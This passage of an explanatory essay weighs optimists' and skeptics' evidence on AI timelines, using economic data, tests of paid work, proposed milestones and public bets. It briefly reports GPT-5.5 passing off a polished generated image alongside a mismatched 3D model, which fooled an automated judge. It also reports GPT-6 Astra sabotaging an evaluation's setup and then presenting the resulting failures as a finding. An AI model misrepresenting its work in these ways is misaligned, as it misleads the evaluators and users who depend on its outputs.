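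Patel's best evidence is that advances in AI have so far applied to many tasks. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also worked for images and general text. He expects a year of automated research to bring as much progress as the period from GPT-3 to GPT-6, during which models improved at nearly everything. But he calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence. This history is therefore stronger evidence for his claim that faster research will improve AI across the board than for his claim that one more leap of that size will be enough to surpass people at everything.

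## Why do skeptics look for proof in the economy?

If AI could soon outdo the best experts in every field, it should already be very valuable in ordinary work. Skeptics therefore look for its effects in data that AI companies don't control, such as national productivity figures, payrolls and the accounts of firms that buy AI. Employers who use AI also notice when it fails at tasks that benchmark designers didn't think to include.

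### From the laboratory to the office

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest account of why those effects should come slowly. They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, in which people change how they work to suit the technology.

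Each stage has its own delays. A developer can release a stronger model in a day, but a product also has to work predictably. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Customers then have to learn which tasks they can trust the product with. Adaptation takes longest, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to trail capability by decades in work where mistakes are dangerous.

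The main analogy in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is electrification. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. They gained much more after rebuilding their factories around many small motors, which took decades.

Observable events could show this theory to be wrong. If hospitals, banks and courts let AI make consequential decisions within a year or two of it becoming able to, the supposed speed limits would not be real. The same would be true if a new model raised output across many industries before anyone had built products around it or reorganised a workplace. Fast progress on benchmarks would not count against the theory, because that progress concerns only invention. Narayanan's September prediction of no sudden break would be wrong if AI automated the tasks in most cognitive jobs and mass layoffs followed within months.

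Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, which seems to count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, so this figure mostly measures early adoption. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that in an August survey of 21,648 workers by the consulting firm PwC, 53% of American employees used AI at least a few times a year and only 32% used it often.

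*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't an argument against its account of diffusion.

### Half a job, ten times as fast

The skeptics' case also rests on the same arithmetic that limits the speed-up of AI research. If AI makes a share *a* of a job's hours *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

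1 / [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*]

If AI does half the work in a 40-hour week ten times as fast, that half takes two hours instead of 20. The other half still takes 20 hours, so the week's work takes 22 hours and the job as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast.

Much of that gain is lost if the AI is unreliable. Suppose the worker spends five hours checking the AI's output and another five redoing a quarter of it by hand. The week's work now takes 32 hours, and the speed-up is only 1.25.

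| Share of hours AI speeds up | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Optimists use this arithmetic too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate less than half of an AI researcher's work and so should less than double researchers' productivity, unless they switched to projects that need huge amounts of basic engineering. The formula assumes a fixed mix of work, but people do more of whatever becomes easier.

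The last column of the table also supports the optimists' case. If AI does its share of the work instantly, raising that share from 50% to 90% of the hours makes a job five times as fast, and raising it from 90% to 99% makes the job ten times as fast again. Small economic effects today could therefore be followed by very large ones if AI keeps taking over the remaining work. Narayanan expects people to keep the part that is hard to specify, so the two sides disagree about whether AI's share will ever get close to 100%.

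In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu applied similar accounting to the American economy. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that about 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years, and that automation would cut their cost by about 14.4%:

20% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Daron Acemoglu concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than about 0.66% in total over ten years.

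The method is still useful, but its inputs came from studies of early chatbots and image-recognition systems, before AI agents could work for hours unaided. If four times as many tasks were worth automating and automating each one saved twice as much, the estimated gain would be about 5%, or half a percentage point a year, which is noticeable but far short of an industrial revolution.

Newer estimates exceed Acemoglu's. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey of executives. They thought AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the past three years and would add 0.6 points a year over the next three. The past gains alone total about 0.6%, nearly as much as Acemoglu allowed for ten years. The comparison is loose, because output per worker also rises when firms buy more equipment, and executives may misjudge AI's effect on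 their firms.

### Tests of whole paid projects

Some tests fall between benchmarks and national statistics by giving AI real jobs. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work, including product animations, architectural plans, data analysis and web applications. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean was 28.9 hours and about $630. For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

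When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Evaluators called much of the failed work amateurish, and over a third of the failures were incomplete. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) gives a score of 17.9% for Fable 5.1, which was released two months before Fable 5.2. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) lists the November scores.

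| Date | System | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The top score has doubled about every three months and can double only once more, since the maximum is 100%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks this result alone shows that the model can do tasks that were previously impossible. The result is hard to dismiss as training for tidy problems, since the projects require video, sound and three-dimensional models.

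The index also gives reason to doubt the time horizon, a measure optimists favour. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on these projects does not fall as human completion time rises, so a time horizon would describe the results poorly. The models tested in July could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some artwork that would take a person hours.

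The work is hard to judge. GPT-5.5 once used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, then supplied it alongside a crude three-dimensional model that looked nothing like the picture. An automated judge, which the center had calibrated on earlier models, gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times as high as people did.

Even a perfect score would leave a lot of paid work untested. The organisers excluded physical labour, projects that need direct contact with clients, and work whose value takes a long time to appear. Somebody had also written each brief and collected the files before the AI started. Mollick (2026) makes the related point in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is just one of many tasks in most jobs.

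AI looks much better on OpenAI's test GDPval. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, and *GDPval* (2025) estimates that the average task takes an expert seven hours. An expert compares an AI's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, a figure Arora examines in detail in *GDPVAL* (2025).

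GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so the same model matched professionals on most office documents but on almost none of the freelance projects. Quoting only one of these results can make AI in late 2025 look either nearly ready to replace office workers or nearly useless. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval for a different reason. GDPval picks fields by their share of the economy, but they argue that AI's impact is very uneven and that many tasks are not valuable enough to justify the price of a top model. Their own test covers fields such as chip design, biology and finance. If they are right, an economy-wide average is a poor place to look for AI's first large effects.

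Epoch AI ran a smaller experiment on its own staff's work, giving six models eleven tasks that included designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that the models still failed, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs produced nothing, then reported this as a finding about those models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models also fell short of the employee standard in November.

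Epoch's experience suggests why AI's economic effects might arrive late and then quickly. Work that meets 65% of the standard saves some time, but a person still needs to find and fix the mistakes. Once a model could make an acceptable basic chart on most first attempts, Epoch partly automated that task and dropped it from the test.

### The economy in late 2026

National figures show little sign of a transformation. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, finds that American productivity growth has not accelerated since modern AI arrived, after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Revenue per worker and profit margins have risen at the seven largest technology companies and stayed flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500. Some benefits would not appear in these figures. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI gives Americans $172 billion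 in value each year beyond what they pay for it.

The labour market looks ordinary overall. Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that unemployment fell to 4.03% in November, the lowest since January 2025, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who were in work held steady at 80.7%. In the executive survey, 78% of firms used AI, and executives saw almost no net effect on employment over three years.

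Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is less than 0.1% of American jobs. The count misses companies that replace people without saying so, and it may include some that blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales. In a June business survey by S&P Global, the share of firms where AI had reduced staff was 5 percentage points higher than the share where it had increased staff. In McKinsey's surveys, 32% of respondents a year ago expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months, but this year 14% say it did.

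AI's effect on hiring may be reaching junior workers first. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measured how closely American companies' share prices moved with weekly use of AI agents, then compared the result with 34.8 million job advertisements. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in advertised jobs over the next six months and 3.20% lower over nine. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. General AI use did not predict growth in advertised jobs after Tsyvinski accounted for agent use, which fits the idea that AI affects hiring when it can finish work rather than only advise on it. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and a company that investors think AI will hurt may cut hiring for that reason alone.

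Freelancing is the obvious place to check whether success on the Remote Labor Index affects real markets. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found demand shifting between kinds of work and larger budgets for projects that involve AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, frames the wider question as a race between what AI can do and the work at which people keep a comparative advantage. So far, that work has grown fast enough to keep most people employed.

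### Would the economy give enough warning?

Optimists reply that this evidence arrives too late to be useful. If firms take two years to reorganise around a new ability, and time horizons keep doubling every four months, AI will be able to handle tasks 64 times as long by the time that ability shows up in productivity figures. The delay matters even more if AI companies automate their own research first, because a few laboratories could reach superintelligence while the rest of the economy looked much as it does now.

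The skeptics' opponents can also say that ordinary productivity growth is weak evidence against them. Suppose the chance of ordinary growth in 2026 was 85% if superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and 98% if it won't. Someone who saw ordinary growth after putting the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 30% should lower it only to about 27%. Skeptics who accept the electrification analogy can't easily object, because they already agree that a powerful technology can take decades to raise productivity. A capable AI might have little economic effect while it spreads slowly, so the lack of a large effect can't show that AI isn't capable.

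Revenue responds faster. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He argues that prices probably understate AI's value, since competition from free models keeps them low. By his figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. It has also exceeded most forecasts.

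Skeptics answer that revenue shows AI is useful, not that it is general. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning about $100 billion a year by July 2026. Suppose the world has 30 million programmers, who cost their employers $50,000 a year each, or $1.5 trillion in all. If employers paid about 7% of that for a programming tool, the tool would earn about $100 billion a year even if it were useless to everyone else.

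Spending may also exceed the benefits so far. American executives in the survey expect to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year. Output per American worker is roughly $190,000, so a 0.6% gain over three years is worth about $1,100 a year. On these rough figures, firms are buying AI mostly for the benefits they expect in the future, and they could cut back if it disappoints.

Skeptics couldn't explain revenue as the success of a tool for one profession if it rose well above that profession's total pay. If revenue merely tripled each year, it would reach $900 billion by July 2028 and $2.7 trillion a year later, well above the total pay of the programmers in the example. The growth can't continue for long either way. At the 2025 rate, revenue would exceed the world's present output, roughly $110 trillion, by 2031.

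### Which figures should separate the two sides?

The optimists' most extreme economic prediction is easy to tell apart from the skeptics'. Williams describes the idea that superintelligence might compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If output per worker normally grows 2% a year, fitting a century of that growth into ten years would raise it about sevenfold, or 22% a year. The table gives rough inferences from the two positions, assuming that optimists such as Patel are right about expert-level AI by 2030 and that its effects spread quickly.

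| Figure | Late 2026 | Fast transformation | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion in July | Over $2 trillion by the end of 2029 | Hundreds of billions by the end of 2029 |
| Hiring for desk jobs | Fewer junior openings at exposed firms | Senior openings and total employment also fall by about 2030 | People's tasks change, but total employment holds up |
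| AI's yearly addition to productivity growth | 0.2 points, by executives' estimates | Several points by the early 2030s, then far more | Under 1 point into the early 2030s |

Revenue should be the first measure to distinguish between the two sides' predictions, perhaps by 2028, and productivity the last. Neither side's view depends on unusual productivity figures for 2027. Someone like Alexander, who expects human-level AI by 2034 but thinks it will spread through the economy more slowly, would not be surprised by ordinary growth even then.

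A high score on tests of whole jobs alongside an unchanged labour market would be the most telling result. If AI completes nearly all the projects on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027, and firms in 2030 still employ as many designers, analysts and programmers as they do today, Narayanan will have been right that people's work consists largely of what they do between tasks.

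## Which milestones have forecasters proposed as decisive?

Economic figures may not separate optimists from skeptics before 2028, so forecasters have looked for tests that could do it sooner. A milestone is useful for this purpose if it meets five conditions:

1. The two sides expect different outcomes.
2. Both say beforehand how each outcome would change their views.
3. People can judge the outcome without dispute.
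4. Nobody can pass by a trick or a fluke.
5. The answer comes early enough to matter.

Few proposals meet all five conditions, partly because the conditions conflict. A year of real work tests an AI better than an exam does, but it takes longer and the results are easier to dispute.

### Newman's search for a good test

In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), software engineer Steve Newman called for milestones that test real work instead of stand-ins such as chess and the bar exam, and that exclude flukes. In 1984, for example, a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book by a simple program called Racter. It would have met the milestone of AI writing a published book, although readers cared about it only because a computer had written it.

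Newman's candidate milestones included making requested improvements to open-source software, completing jobs from online marketplaces, writing a good novel, and working as an executive assistant. Another was deciding whether an upset customer deserves a refund, with no more supervision than a human employee gets. To do that safely, an AI would have to resist customers' attempts to trick it.

Many of these tests have a flaw that Newman calls self-pollution. Suppose a software project lists 1,000 requested improvements and a new AI can make 600 of them. Once it has, it can make none of the remaining 400, so its score on open requests falls from 60% to zero although its ability hasn't changed. Counting the share of *completed* requests that AI handled alone avoids this, but that figure lags behind ability and can't test any one model. Jobs change in a similar way, as employers give people more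 of the work that AI can't do.

Newman concluded that only two of his milestones seemed to meet all his criteria: acing the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. AI has since proved theorems far harder than anything on the Putnam, yet many skeptics have hardly changed their view of its wider abilities. The criteria did not require anyone to say in advance what reaching a milestone would show.

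### Automating AI research

Optimists expect AI to automate AI research before most other work, so milestones in that field should come early. The least demanding is the AI Futures Project's automated coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human programmers. In August, Lifland and colleagues forecast its arrival from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 and thought it would have to reach about 20 for an automated coder. In their simplest model, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so it must double about 4.2 times to rise from 1 to 19. At Kokotajlo's estimate of five months per doubling, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

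The forecasters' overall medians, which combined several methods, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

Small changes in a definition can move such dates a long way. Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple their median. She distinguishes three levels of automation:

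- **Adequacy:** AI could keep research moving, however slowly, with no people at all.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed research up, as it would in chess.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. She defines full automation as a point a little beyond parity, where the leading company's progress would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff. The "superhuman AI researcher" milestone is similar to parity, but compares AI with the world's best human researchers.

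No company will fire its researchers to test whether AI has reached a milestone, so people would have to rely on surveys and internal data. Adequacy is especially hard to observe, because nobody would hand research over to an AI that could barely do it.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop that brought together AI companies, government, academia and civil society. It concludes that new data might not resolve the dispute either, because people with different forecasts also make different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, someone who expects bottlenecks can read a rapid rise in automation as a sign that AI is doing the easy parts first.

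### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on a much wider test. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had just left OpenAI. He wins the bet if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
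| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; translate proofs into a form a computer can check |

An AI that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the last four. Translating proofs looks the most promising, given how much formal mathematics AI produced in 2026. But the amended terms require success on all 20 papers in a test set, and an AI that can translate 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of translating all 20. It would also need to produce a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery. The bet could therefore depend on whether the judges count a mathematical proof as a scientific discovery.

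The terms are fairly hard to game. Brundage can't use ten separate systems, and each task has a suggested budget of $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks. The judges decide what is technically feasible, so a task doesn't count as failed just because no company has tried it.

Brundage staked $20,000 against $2,000, so he would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. An early forecast by 54 people on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

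Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but they do not say what seven would show. One reader said the books, screenplays and discoveries require more than AGI. An AI could fail all three and still do most office work, so a win for Marcus would be weaker evidence against general AI than a win for Brundage would be for it.

Alexander's milestone in *My AI Opinions* is AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This is closer to what employers care about but harder to judge. Readers of Astral Codex Ten tried to turn it into a bet. One combined the 25% chance of AGI by 2027 with a 25% chance of quick diffusion to get a 1-in-16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge-work positions by 2030. The reader still wanted to agree on what "knowledge work" means and to count jobs created in the meantime.

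### Robots and discoveries

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks to avoid betting on unpredictable advances in hardware, but the two sides differ sharply over such tasks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, discuss self-sufficient AI, which could maintain itself and keep expanding if every human died. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years away.

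This milestone would come far too late to settle the debate, but Cotra's and Lee's reasons suggest earlier ones. Cotra thinks AI would need millions of robots and only a few thousand people. Lee thinks it would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, for jobs such as climbing telephone poles. If manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots a year and double output every year, annual output will pass a million in about seven years and 100 million in about thirteen. Cotra's date is therefore plausible if a few million robots are enough, but not if AI needs hundreds of millions.

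Lee also doubts that robots will be durable. A robot that goes back to the factory for repairs every week is useless to most businesses, however skilled its hands are. Both sides could track how long robots work between repairs and would have data within a few years.

Household tests are simpler. Newman's test requires a robot to do laundry, clean up or cook in several homes that its developers have never seen, with only the help a house-sitter would get. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, from 2022, includes the narrower task of unloading an ordinary dishwasher and stacking the dishes in a cabinet without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time.

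For science outside mathematics, Newman set a lower bar than the Nobel Prize. A general AI system would have to produce a discovery or engineering design that earned a place in a competitive journal or a commercial product on its merits. Specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would not count. He would allow for luck in the first few results but treat several, across different fields, as strong evidence of an important new level of ability. His test is easier to apply than Marcus and Brundage's, because Nobel committees often wait decades to recognise a discovery.

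### Explosive growth

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. The odds imply a 20% chance of this happening.

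The unusually precise terms specify the official data series, which estimate decides a close result, and that only humans count toward the population, in case statisticians ever include AI systems. Measuring from the previous peak keeps a recovery from being mistaken for a boom. If output per person fell 10% and then rose 17%, it would be only about 5% above the old peak.

The economist Caplan sets looser terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, in any year up to 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in twenty years takes growth of about 7% a year. Including a collapse lets Karnofsky bet that AI will have extreme effects without saying whether they will be good, but it makes his victory harder to interpret.

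### Letting one person decide

People argue about whether AGI already exists. Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra rejected a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI and called for clearer milestones. For one question in its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had made Nick Bostrom the judge instead of defining AGI.

Domain experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave a 1% chance. If he does, the experts will have given that outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only 1.09 times as much as the experts did (99/91), which would barely distinguish the groups. Bostrom could also use a generous definition of AGI, or not comment. Naming him makes the question easier to settle, but it doesn't establish what either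 group should conclude from the answer.

### The main proposals

A dash means that the proposal, or the debate around it, contains no clear commitment from that side.

| Milestone | Proposer and date | Exact threshold | Status in December 2026 | What optimists say it would show | What skeptics say it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project, 2025 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI | Not reached | Full research automation is near | Faster AI research, perhaps nothing wider |
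| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project, 2025 | A company would prefer AI alone to the world's best researchers without AI | Not reached | Much faster progress, then superintelligence | Progress may still stall for lack of compute or data |
| Full automation of AI research | Cotra, January 2026 | Firing all technical staff slows progress by under 25% | Not reached | Progress speeds up massively | An intelligence explosion may not follow |
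| Most desk jobs | Alexander, June 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Not reached | AGI has arrived | People still do the work between tasks |
| Ten tasks | Marcus and Brundage, December 2024 | Eight of ten by the end of 2027 | Undecided | Strong evidence of generality | The same |
| Laundry | Newman, 2023 | A robot succeeds in several unfamiliar homes | Undecided | – | – |
| Discoveries outside mathematics | Newman, 2023 | Several, by general AI, in competitive journals or products | No agreed verdict | – | – |
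| Bostrom's verdict | Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | He affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | Undecided | – | – |
| Explosive growth | MacAskill, Moll and others, August 2026 | 15% above the previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033 | Undecided | – | – |

### What Kokotajlo and Erdil expect in 2027

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20%. In their November conversation with Patel, Erdil said they disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which recursive self-improvement continues on a fixed supply of computing power and data, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo expects automated research to fix AI's present weaknesses fairly quickly, including its need for far more examples than people need.

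Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives an older forecast, in which Erdil's median for US economic growth above 5% a year was 2055–2060. The milestones differ, but full automation would almost certainly bring growth that fast, so Erdil's forecast seems to have moved earlier by at least fifteen years.

Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. These are bold predictions, and beating the games would satisfy much of one of Marcus and Brundage's tasks. But the predictions won't help decide between Erdil's forecast and Kokotajlo's, because Kokotajlo presumably expects at least as much. If AI failed at both, both forecasters would have reason to move their dates later.

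A better test is whether AI fully automates AI research in 2027, which Kokotajlo thinks is slightly more likely than not. He says full automation has to come before superintelligence, so superintelligence in 2027 should be less likely than full automation, although Patel summarizes him as expecting superintelligence that year.

Suppose Kokotajlo's chance of an explosion before 2029 is 60%, and he gives 55% to full automation in 2027. Suppose Erdil gives automation 15%. If it happens, they put the chance of an explosion at 85% and 50% respectively. These figures are invented, apart from Erdil's starting 20%, but they determine what each should believe if it doesn't happen:

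| | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| AI research fully automated in 2027 | 85% | 50% | 35 |
| Not fully automated in 2027 | 29% | 15% | 15 |

If a year passed without full automation, most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil would disappear, mainly because Kokotajlo would have to change his mind. They would still disagree widely if full automation arrived, because Erdil also doubts what would follow. The next step would be to measure progress at a company whose computing power had stayed roughly level. If its software made several years' worth of progress in six months, Erdil would lose his main reason for doubt.

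### Three milestones scored

The table shows how three milestones score on each of the five conditions, from 0 (fails) to 2 (passes). The scores are judgments, and other people might reasonably change several by a point.

| Condition | Marcus–Brundage bet | Full automation of AI research | 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sides expect different outcomes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both say how they would update | 1 | 1 | 0 |
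| People can judge it without dispute | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| It is hard to game | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| It comes early enough | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Marcus and Brundage's bet is the best of these proposals because it has an early deadline and both men have said what eight successes would mean. Its weaknesses are that "Oscar-calibre" is a matter of taste and that they did not say what a failure would mean.

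Full research automation and 15% growth have the same total for opposite reasons. Automation would be an early warning, but a company would hold most of the evidence and might gain or lose money by announcing it. Official statisticians would confirm 15% growth, but only after AI had changed the economy.

### What should move optimists?

Optimists rely heavily on trends, so it should count against them if a trend slows. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts METR's 50% time horizon at about 30 seconds in 2022. If the horizon grows tenfold a year from one working week in November 2026, it should reach about ten working weeks by November 2027. If it reaches only two, the doubling time will have lengthened from under four months to a year.

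METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours makes this a poor test, because a real stall could be hard to distinguish from noise. An alternative is coding uplift, which should rise from 2 to about 10 by the end of 2027 on Kokotajlo's August figures. If careful measurements then showed an uplift of 3, uplift minus one would have doubled only once in sixteen months. This test would require better measurements than staff surveys.

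Missed dates should matter too, but how much depends on what the forecaster predicted. A miss would not refute the scenario in *AI 2027* outright, because the forecasters' medians were later. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an automated coder before late November 2027. If that date passes without one, his median should move to his old 75th percentile, even if nothing else has changed. Lifland's August forecast would hardly move, because its median was January 2030. But Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, so if none arrives that year, it would count against each of them.

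Optimists who postpone their predicted date by a year every year, without becoming less confident, are not learning from their missed predictions. Skeptics make the same mistake when they concede each new result but don't change their forecasts.

### Do bets hold people to their word?

Bets help because people remember their own forecasts as better than they were, and written terms make it harder to claim afterwards to have expected the result all along. A public record without money at stake can partly serve the same purpose. Kokotajlo, Erdil and Cotra published their expectations in a 2023 dialogue, *AI Timelines*. A later review posted there found Kokotajlo's expectations for 2024 somewhat too aggressive, but progress substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario.

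Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who doubted short timelines, made the 2022 offer that included the dishwasher. They bet at even odds that at most one event on their list would happen by January 1, 2026. The list also included a score above 80% on every MMLU task and a training run costing $1 billion. A prediction market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, later put their chance of winning at 8%. Barnett went on to argue for shorter timelines in the Epoch AI podcast where Erdil defended longer ones.

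People learn little from thresholds that are too extreme. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a pessimist wins $25,000 if at least two of three conditions are met by the end of 2026. Two of the conditions are annual revenue below $1.6 billion for OpenAI and below $400 million for Anthropic. By July, the companies' combined revenue was running at about $100 billion a year, so the pessimist has almost certainly lost. But someone could think AI companies are badly overvalued without expecting their revenue to fall that far.

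Combining many conditions creates a different problem. The writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a wager that the economy will stay "normal" until February 2029, and deBoer wins only if all 17 conditions hold. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer as saying he chose economic measures to stop people from moving the goalposts. *Will the US economy still be normal* lists market odds for the conditions, including 86% that GDP stays between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. The odds are only 71% that no official occupational category loses half its jobs. Some categories are small enough for that to happen anyway, as zeshen points out in *zeshen's shortform*, so deBoer could lose because one minor occupation shrank in an otherwise normal economy.

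Causes unrelated to AI can also decide an economic bet. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, describes a bet that Manheim wins if American unemployment averages above 8% in 2027. The rate was about 4% in November 2026. Manheim could win because of an ordinary recession, or lose despite mass automation if displaced workers stopped looking for jobs.

The odds on a bet about explosive growth are a poor guide to how likely the bettors think it is. Someone who expects such growth may also expect to be rich when it comes, so the winnings would matter less to them. If MacAskill valued a dollar in that world at half its present worth, he would need a 33% chance of winning to break even at 4:1, rather than 20%. Moll's side has to wait until early 2034 to collect, and no money is held in escrow. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested repeated two-year contracts to strengthen the incentives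 in long bets.

Losing a bet also doesn't force anyone to change their mind. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, challenged Musk's forecast for the end of 2025, and an investor offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. Even if both sides accept such a bet, the loser can pay and keep the same theory. With conditional forecasts, like those in the eight-week study, people at least commit to an update in advance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks whether AI can make conditional forecasts as well as it makes ordinary ones. If it can, the two sides could compare their planned updates with those of a disinterested AI.

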